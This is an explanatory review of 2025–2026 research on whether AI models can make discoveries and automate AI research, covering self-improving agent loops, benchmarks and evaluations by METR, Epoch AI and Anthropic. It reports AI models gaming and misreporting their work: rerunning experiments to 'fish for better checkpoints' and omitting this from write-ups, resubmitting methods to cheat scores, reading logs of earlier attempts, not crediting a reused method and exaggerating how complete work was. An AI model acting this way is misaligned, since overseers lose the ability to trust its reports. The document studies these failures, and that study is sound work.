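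In 1911, Einstein still lacked mainly the right mathematics. In 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him to the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had begun in 1854. A model that had read both the physics and the mathematics literature might find this link. A model trained only on text from before 1907 would face a harder test of invention, because it would also have to come up with the equivalence principle.

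Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, predicts in *LLMs can't jump* that models will fail at that step. Zahavy distinguishes induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (deriving consequences) and abduction (proposing a new explanation). On this view, models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. Einstein had little data to find patterns in and, according to Zahavy, reached the equivalence principle by imagining a physical sensation, which a model without a body cannot do.

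Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply that Max Planck did not need to imagine any sensation in 1900 to explain the light given off by hot objects. He assumed that energy comes in fixed amounts proportional to the light's frequency (*E* = *hν*). Balani and Panda think models instead lack a physical mechanism that penalises errors enough to force the models to revise their beliefs.

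*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests a smaller part of Zahavy's claim. It gave models problems whose stated constraints ruled out the usual answer, and several models gave a correct one instead. But the models were told the constraints, whereas Einstein had to decide which assumptions to give up.

Zahavy wrote in January 2026, before that year's mathematics results. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that new mathematics does not come from induction, deduction or abduction alone. The code in the Unique Games proof counts against the claim that models can only derive consequences, because somebody has to think of a construction before proving anything about it. But Khot had posed the Unique Games question 24 years earlier, and the unit-distance and Navier–Stokes problems also came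 from people.

Researchers have begun to train models on old text. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900 to see whether it could work towards modern physics. Ranke-4B, a family of models announced in December 2025 mainly for historical research, used 80 billion tokens and includes a version whose knowledge ends in 1913.

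A keen reader would need about 26 lifetimes to read Hla's corpus, which is far more than Einstein could have read but only 1/1,500 the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Models learn slowly from text, so a small model's failure would be weak evidence about what a large one could do. The supply of old text also limits the size of the corpus for any model trained only on it.

A success would be hard to interpret too. A wrongly dated scan or a later edition with a modern preface could give away part of the answer. The people who write the prompts know the expected answer, so their questions could steer the model towards it. Developers would also have to teach the model to reason without using any modern problems or solutions.

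Mishra, Sahu and colleagues' *AInstein* restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, which avoids the need for an old corpus. A current model may still recognise the discovery from the puzzle.

Testing agents in a made-up world avoids this problem because no book describes its rules. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, runs tests in which agents must work out the hidden rules of a simulated world by experiment. In early runs, agents could sometimes see old logs, and some tried to read about previous attempts instead of finding the rules themselves.

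## Improving AI systems when results can be scored

Developers can score many changes to an AI system automatically. They can time a program, count the tasks an agent completes, or train a small model and measure its error on text it hasn't seen. A model can therefore make hundreds of attempts at an improvement and keep the few that succeed, much as it can with proofs that a computer checks in Lean.

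### What a system can change

People and agents can redesign an AI system at five levels, from the instructions it receives to the choice of what to research.

| Level | Example of a change | Who makes it now | What benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | A better file editor for an agent | People and agents | The agent itself, from its next task |
| Code that runs the model | A faster program for multiplying matrices | People and agents | The current model runs more cheaply, or its successor trains faster |
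| Training recipe | New training data or a new way to reward answers | People, and agents mostly on small models | The model that developers train with it |
| Architecture | A new form of attention | Mostly people | Usually a successor, because the change needs new weights |
| Research direction | Working on memory instead of speed | Mostly people | No model directly, but it determines which changes anyone tries |

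An agent with a better file editor can use it to make the next change, so improvements to tools can build on one another within hours, but a better training recipe has no effect until somebody trains a model with it. The levels also overlap, because one file may contain both a small model's architecture and its training program, and an agent can then change both.

### Propose, run, score and repeat

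Most automated attempts at any of these levels use the same loop:

1. A model proposes a change, usually an edit to a program.
2. Software runs the changed program.
3. An evaluator, which is another program, scores the result.
4. The software stores the program with its score and includes some of the best ones in the model's next prompt.
5. The loop repeats until the time or money runs out.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent that works this way. Gemini Flash, a fast model, produces a wide range of ideas, and the stronger Gemini Pro adds more considered ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, in which the model supplies mutations and the evaluator determines which programs survive.

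Scoring is often the slowest step. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that some AlphaEvolve experiments allowed 1,000 seconds to test each program. Testing 10,000 programs one after another could then take nearly four months, so the software tests many at once.

AlphaEvolve's best-documented contribution to training AI concerns a kernel, a small program that carries out one type of calculation on a chip. It found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which made a kernel used in Gemini 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These two figures show roughly how much of the training time the kernel took up. If "23 percent faster" means 1.23 times as much work per second, then:

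saving in the kernel's running time = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 18.7 percent

kernel's share of training time = 1 ÷ 18.7 ≈ 5.3 percent

Even cutting the kernel's running time to zero would therefore have shortened training by only about 5 percent. To save much more, AlphaEvolve would have to improve many other parts of the training program.

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When Google DeepMind described the rule, it had been in use for more than a year and had recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit for multiplying matrices, and sped up one version of FlashAttention, a memory-saving method for computing attention, by up to 32.5 percent.

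AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has reduced the time needed to train their successors. Google DeepMind says optimising kernels now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. But training a model in 1 percent less time doesn't necessarily make it better at finding further savings.

People still decide what AlphaEvolve should improve. A user has to describe the problem, write a simple program to start from and provide the evaluator. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. For example, if the evaluator rewards speed but doesn't check every result, the fastest program may skip part of the calculation.

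By May 2026 other companies were using AlphaEvolve. According to daily.dev's summary of a Google DeepMind update, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its models. Gains this large are probably easier to get on code that experts haven't tuned as heavily as Gemini's. The method doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

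### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the new version would do better. Nobody can prove this in practice for a realistic AI system. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their system edits its own code, and its score on a programming benchmark then shows whether the edit helped.

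The experiment started with a single agent that had two tools, a command line and a simple file editor. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed throughout. In each of 80 rounds, the software chose an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It was more likely to choose agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent had some chance. The chosen agent read the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposed one new feature and added it to a copy of its code. The new version went into the archive if it could still edit code.

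The share of tasks the agents solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

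Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent made every change, so later versions could not use their better tools to improve themselves further. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, the software kept no archive and always modified the latest working version, so a bad change held back everything after it. The full system beat both. Two ancestors of its best agent scored worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

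The next table shows how well the changes carried over to other models and benchmarks.

| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

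The gains are too large to be chance, and they did not depend on one model. But the researchers deliberately started with a basic agent. Anthropic's engineers had already built a simple agent with a command line and a find-and-replace editor, and in October 2024 the company reported that it scored 49 percent on SWE-bench Verified with the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to reach roughly the same level. It usefully reproduced good engineering automatically, but it did not take the model beyond what people had already achieved with it.

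The rules for choosing agents and keeping the archive also stayed fixed, so the system could not improve its own search method. Some related systems remove this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, introduced in 2026, can also edit the procedure that produces the changes, and that this improved performance in several fields. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of an agent's descendants to guide the search, and Live-SWE-agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a task.

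These systems mainly improve the software around a model. New model weights have since made a larger difference. In experiments by Belcak and colleagues, GPT 5.6 Sol solved more than 80 percent of the SWE-bench tasks.

### Races to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants start from an open-source program that trains a model with 124 million weights, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. They have eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27) on a fixed set of web text. Between June 2024 and May 2025, entrants cut the record from 45 minutes to under 3. They also invented Muon, a method for adjusting the weights that later proved useful for training much larger models.

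Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the race into 19 tasks. Each task gives an agent the program behind one record and asks it to match the next. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and an agent cut it to 9, the agent would score 50 percent. Without hints, none of the agents averaged more than 20 percent. The agents ran on models from early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

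The researchers also tested whether improvements would accumulate by giving o3-mini full hints but making it build each new version on its own previous one. It recovered about 60 percent of the first improvement and 20 percent of the second, and by the third it had no speedup left. It recovered about 60 percent of the second improvement when it started from the human program. A self-improving system has to build on its own work, so faults in one version can make the next one worse.

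Those models are now old. The evaluation group METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September 2026 release, and it did markedly better than earlier Claude models on a restricted version of the speedrun, though its training may have included similar tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists several automated loops from the same year. In AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small model and uses a fixed score to decide which changes to keep. The company Prime Intellect ran a large automated search on the NanoGPT speedrun, and another company, Weco, used a loop to improve an agent's tools and instructions.

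On RE-Bench, an older test, AI agents beat human experts when time was short, but the experts gained more from extra time. METR introduced the benchmark in November 2024 with seven machine learning tasks, such as speeding up a kernel or a training program, and had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents, which could test ideas much faster, scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

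In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of its automated AI research tasks. The company did not run these tasks on Mythos 5.1 because they no longer helped it judge how close a model was to automating research. It still judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers, so the tasks had left out much of what those researchers do.

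### Agents that change how other models are trained

Some experiments let agents work on a training method and measure the resulting model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find a way to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. A method's score is the fraction it closes of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, nine agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

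*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the same approach to ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in models with 2 to 7 billion weights. For each behaviour, four agents first wrote a survey of the research literature. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the survey and the other agents' results, choose a method and describe it in a short paper. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

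For each benchmark, the score is the share of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which heavily penalises uneven results. Closing 80, 50 and 20 percent of the gaps gives:

(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43

If a method leaves any of the benchmarks unimproved, its whole score is zero. The best methods achieved these scores:

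| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Giving false answers under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in a document | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% |
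| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without good grounds | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

All ten methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

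The 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The people had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would still score about 5 points above average. This can't explain the largest gains, but it could matter where the margin was small. The agents have a clearer advantage on cost, at about $4 an hour each compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers.

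The methods may also have done some harm. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their test could miss drops of up to about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop on its own could be due to chance, but if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 experiments.

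Good results also depended on using several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on only one prompt injection test, the best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that test. It closed 2.0 percent on a second test and −11.9 percent on a third, where it made the model worse. The researchers also caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

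One of their experiments comes closer to a model improving its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable but had not yet had most of its training in good behaviour. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an audit covering ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. But people had chosen the audit and the failures, and Sonnet 5 could change only the data, not the training method.

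### Knowing the literature or trying many times

An agent in such a loop benefits both from having read a great deal and from being able to make many attempts, and researchers can't easily separate the two effects. Taking away an agent's access to papers doesn't remove what it learned from papers in training, so tests that do this measure only the benefit of being able to consult them.

The speedrun benchmark offers a fairly direct test because agents faced the same tasks with and without a description of the human solution. o3-mini, generally the best of the four models when it had hints, recovered these shares of the human improvement, depending on how the software organised its attempts:

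| Hint | Share recovered by o3-mini |
|---|---|
| None | Under 20% |
| Pseudocode, an outline of the code in near-English | 40–43% |
| Description in ordinary prose | 16–26% |
| Short paper | 12–25% |
| All three | 24–46% |

A short paper helped little, if at all, while an outline of the code roughly doubled the score. The models seem to have had more difficulty turning an idea into working code than finding the idea. In another test, Zhao and colleagues added documentation for a programming tool that one record used, which may have been too new for the models to know. o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10 to 6 percent, and DeepSeek-R1's from 9 to 7. Current models use long texts much better, so these results may no longer hold.

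Specialised knowledge made a large difference in writing kernels. In *Kernel Foundry* (2026), 23 percent of the kernels written by DeepSeek-V3, a general model, worked correctly on one set of tasks. A search that repeatedly changed and tested the kernels raised this to 40 percent. When the search started instead from kernels by AutoTriton, a model specialised in writing them, 97 percent worked. The better starting point therefore added 57 percentage points, compared with 17 from the search. *cuPilot* (2025) found that retrieving relevant knowledge led to faster kernels than relying on what the model already knew, though it tested only four tasks.

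Many attempts still help when a model knows enough to produce some working code. In *LLM4LLM* (2026), the best of ten independent kernels was substantially better than the first. Revising a single kernel for ten rounds always produced one that worked, but that kernel often ran slower than the best of several independent attempts, because the model spent many rounds repairing its first approach. The best results came from combining revision with fresh starts and short notes on what had already failed.

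Chen and colleagues tried removing parts of their system while agents worked on sycophancy:

| Available to the agents | Gap closed after 150 methods |
|---|---|
| Literature survey, internet and one another's results | 23.3% |
| Survey and one another's results, but no internet | 29.4% |
| One another's results, but no survey or internet | 20.7% |
| Survey and internet, but not one another's results | 17.1% |

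The experiment can't show how much the literature contributed, because each row comes from a single run and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than the gaps between rows. The survey appears to add almost nine points when the agents have no internet, but they did worse with both the survey and the internet than with the survey alone, which is probably chance. In *PACE* (2026), an agent completed more mathematical proofs when it could search summaries of earlier work.

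Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with an idea from one of the human researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and found no measurable difference in how well the two sets did. When five agents working on jailbreaks started with five different human ideas, they tried a wider variety of methods at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

The agents may have converged partly because of the literature they read. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper, and on power seeking, 95 percent used one popular family of techniques. Reading gave the agents a good starting point but also drew them towards methods that other researchers had already tried. The researchers then reran the search on these two failures and accepted only proposals that an AI judge rated as surprising. The new methods scored at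 least as well as the earlier ones on the benchmarks. In a separate audit of how the models behaved in conversation, the new method for power seeking led to much safer behaviour than the earlier one, but the new method for sycophancy led to worse behaviour.

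## Whether models can do open-ended AI research

An agent that speeds up a training program gets a score after every attempt, but open-ended research has no ready-made way to score results. Researchers have to decide what to measure and how much evidence is enough, and they may work for weeks before learning whether an idea was any good.

The result of an AI experiment may be unclear. Suppose a new training method improves a model's average test score by 1 point, but the scores of identical training runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a researcher trains one model with the method and one without it, the model trained with the better method will score lower about 24 percent of the time. Comparing the averages of ten runs of each reduces this to about 1 percent, but takes ten times as much computation. A poor result could also come from a bug, or from a test model too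 small to benefit.

Expert opinion is noisy too. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent because if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and only half of those are the same, each accepts 12 or 13 that the other rejects, which makes about 25 disagreements.

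An accepted paper is weak evidence that an agent can do research, especially since developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

Researchers can test parts of research judgement by comparing a model's choices with known outcomes or experts' opinions. In one such test, models picked the real results of neuroscience studies more often than neuroscientists did, but other people had already chosen and designed every experiment. A fuller test is to give an agent a whole project and examine what it does.

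### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's invention test, InnovationEval, is of this fuller kind. The human method that the models had to match, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning. When a model writes a program that fails, it may receive a reward of zero, which doesn't indicate which of several hundred tokens caused the failure. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the paper that introduced SDPO, gets more information out of the same attempt:

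1. The model tries to solve the problem.
2. The software adds feedback, such as an error message, to the model's context.
3. With the feedback in view, the model recalculates the probability of each token in its original attempt.
4. Training moves the model's original predictions towards the recalculated ones.

If a token had a probability of 0.60 at first and 0.10 once the error message was in view, its log-probability has changed by:

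ln 0.10 − ln 0.60 ≈ −1.79

Training then makes that token less likely in similar problems, even without an error message. The method also takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to write another attempt.

Some earlier methods gave this kind of detailed feedback but needed a stronger model as a teacher. Others learned from the results of the model's own attempts but got only a weak signal. SDPO combines the advantages of both, so it is the sort of idea one might expect from someone who knew the earlier papers well.

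Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, or about 16 days on eight chips, and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements that the task's rules didn't allow, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 reached 2 percent, which is effectively no improvement.

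Both models reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

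The write-ups also described in detail new mechanisms that had little effect, and barely mentioned the existing work those mechanisms were based on. A laboratory would have to check every result before relying on it, which would use up some of the time it hoped to save.

### When the model already knows the answer

OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, before Epoch AI published its results. Both had probably been trained on the SDPO paper and showed signs of having memorised its details. This made the experiment unsuitable for testing whether they could invent the idea, but useful for testing whether knowing an idea is enough to carry it out.

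Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention the method, though Astra had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several poor results and presented a different change as its main novelty. That change contributed little to its score. Epoch AI also gave the older Fable 5 the full text of the paper. None of the models matched the original result.

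This is like adding one more paper, containing the answer, to the laboratory's shelf of a hundred. Reading it helped, since the best score came from a model that had been given the method, but the models still had trouble turning the idea into a working experiment. Older models had similar trouble in the NanoGPT speedrun tests when given a short paper describing the human solution. Fable 5.1's decision to give up also resembles the example of the 1-point improvement. The method was known to work, so the poor results must have come from the implementation or chance, but the model treated them as evidence against the idea.

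InnovationEval has no human control group, so it can't show how the models compare with a typical researcher. The models fell well short of SDPO, but SDPO worked well enough to publish, and its inventors could choose their own problem. If Epoch AI gave a hundred machine learning researchers the same instructions and 3,000 GPU-hours each, most of them might also fail to match it. The test also covers only one method, and a different one might have been easier or harder for the models to find.

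### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two papers that were not yet public. They then asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

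The first question, from a paper on models' personas, was how to describe and control the character traits a model displays. The second was how to detect when TabPFN, a model for tables of data, is receiving data unlike what it was set up to handle. For example, a hospital's patients might gradually become older than those in the model's examples.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had a virtual machine, rented GPUs and 120 hours. They could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no help with the research itself.

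| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's score, from 1 to 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Share of token budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References in the agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in the human paper | 52 | 69 |

The engineering went much better than predicted. The agents used hundreds of GPU-hours, repaired crashing machines, ran experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of the 11 coauthors who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The literature reviews impressed the reviewers, who considered the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Wide reading seems to have given the agents roughly the ideas that the human authors had started with.

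The agents had more trouble when their first ideas failed. The personas agent set aside 42 hours to explore and planned to compare three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours because a quick test gave some positive results. Much later, it compared that method with an alternative that had the same training budget, and the result overturned its main claim.

The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, mostly because of small experiments, and tried no fundamentally new one in the remaining 100-plus hours. It argued instead that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the human paper, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Six failed attempts don't show that every other approach would fail, particularly when the tests were too small to detect a modest benefit.

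The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds and noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later considered serious. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

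GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same faults as Opus 4.8 when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with it, using OpenAI's agent software, Codex. Sol found a real dataset in which the data had changed over time, an improvement on the mostly artificial examples used before. But it spent most of its $3,000 token budget in two days on small tests of different ideas, leaving little for a larger test or for writing. Its paper made no new contribution either.

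Sol behaved more honestly here than in Epoch AI's experiment. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The Opus agents also dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. The tasks may explain the difference. The models in Epoch AI's experiment had a score to beat and could easily raise their own by repeating runs, while those in the shadow evaluations had to persuade a critical reader. Two projects are too few to test this explanation.

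In a smaller experiment on self-redesign, the researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the logs from early trials and asked it to improve the software around the agents. It made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't fix the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which also rewrote an agent's code, had a benchmark to discard changes that didn't help, whereas Fable 5 had to work out from the logs why the research had gone badly.

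The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary referees. The human authors also had far longer than six days. More time might not have helped much, since the Opus agents left more than half of their token budgets unspent and one declared its paper finished seven hours early. As in Epoch AI's test, no human researcher attempted the questions under the same conditions.

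### Choosing between research proposals

Whole projects take experts days to review, so evaluators can study only a few. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of research judgement that is quicker to score: deciding which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

The study started with 93 proposals that people had written for an Anthropic fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each one to a question that could have prompted it, then wrote new proposals in answer to these and other questions. Four experienced researchers scored each set of new proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

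Experts often disagreed, and their estimated agreement before the discussions was only 53 percent. It rose to 68 percent for revised preferences they held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77 percent.

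Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the experts on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60 percent). Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues tested many models, so it would not be very surprising if the best one reached 60 percent by luck. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, though both were among the strongest models at practical work with tools.

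The models may partly be judging proposals by a different criterion. When both proposals in a pair came from the same prompt, models seemed to concentrate on how well each one answered it, whereas an experienced researcher might prefer a proposal that strays from the prompt towards something more important. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts.

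A comment on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong estimates that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used very few tokens and had no web search. Models might do better if they could look up related work, as might researchers if they had a whole afternoon.

Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so *TASTE* measures agreement with experts rather than success. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Better judgement seems unlikely to explain scores near chance, though, because experts felt confident about the remaining pairs and saw a large difference within each.

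*TastyBench* tests whether models can predict which papers will gain citations fastest, so that it doesn't have to rely on expert opinion. The models it tested did badly, but citations are a doubtful measure of quality, since a paper can attract them because its authors are famous or its subject is fashionable. *TastyBench* itself says the measure may be flawed.

### What METR and Anthropic observed

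METR has tested successive Claude models on both scored and open-ended work. Before Claude Mythos Preview was released in April 2026, METR gave it an unpublished machine learning task that depended on five important insights. The model rediscovered four of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement what Mythos Preview had found. But the model judged the quality of its ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

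In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. On a separate, more open-ended task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

For METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) in September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR ran three types of test itself. The first was the restricted NanoGPT speedrun. In the second, Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. The third, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests reasoning about arguments that no experiment can quickly settle, using examples people have rated.

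Mythos 5.1 did well on the speedrun but fell short of experts on open-ended research and conceptual argument. Anthropic and METR reached compatible conclusions, but not fully independently. METR relied heavily on Anthropic's information, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

| Claude model | Results on scored or well-defined work | Weaknesses or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Found 4 of 5 insights | Poor judgement of ideas, overconfident conclusions |
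| Mythos 5, June | Solved tasks that had defeated earlier public models | Poor choice of success measures |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Strong on the training speedrun | Below experts on research and conceptual argument |
| Mythos 5.2, November | A substantial step above Fable 5.1 | Unlikely to automate AI research fully |

Anthropic also uses a test called CoBench, made up of past engineering problems from the company. These should be closer to its researchers' daily work than public benchmark questions, and their solutions are less likely to be online. But the test leaves out part of the job, because someone at the company has already noticed each problem and decided it was worth solving.

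Watching models at work can reveal faults that such tests miss. Mythos 5.1, for example, tended to exaggerate how complete its work was. If an agent reports that it has tried every promising approach when it has tried only three, a supervisor may drop the project too early.

Successes can also look larger than they are. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview internally, several Anthropic employees reported that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive reports, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

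The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, reports that in biology the model was highly capable of supporting literature reviews and data analysis but poor at recognising how novel an idea was (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). For example, it cited papers with only a superficial connection to the problem and overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Still, in one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. The evaluation did not cover AI research, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 also oversold the novelty of their training methods in Epoch AI's test.

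### Whether the tests are out of date

People who expect AI to automate research soon reply that these tests measured old models. They argue that the laboratories' best internal systems are stronger than the public ones, and that scores have been rising so quickly that a result from July may be out of date by December.

The delays do occur, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model. They also note that Anthropic limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. This restriction may have lowered Fable 5's score on Epoch AI's invention test, but it doesn't explain Sol's score of 15 percent. If it did lower Fable 5's score, the 2 percent result is a poor guide to what the unrestricted model can do.

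Outsiders rarely get to see what internal models can do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive confidential information, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and adds that even with access, it could interpret much of the removed evidence in several ways.

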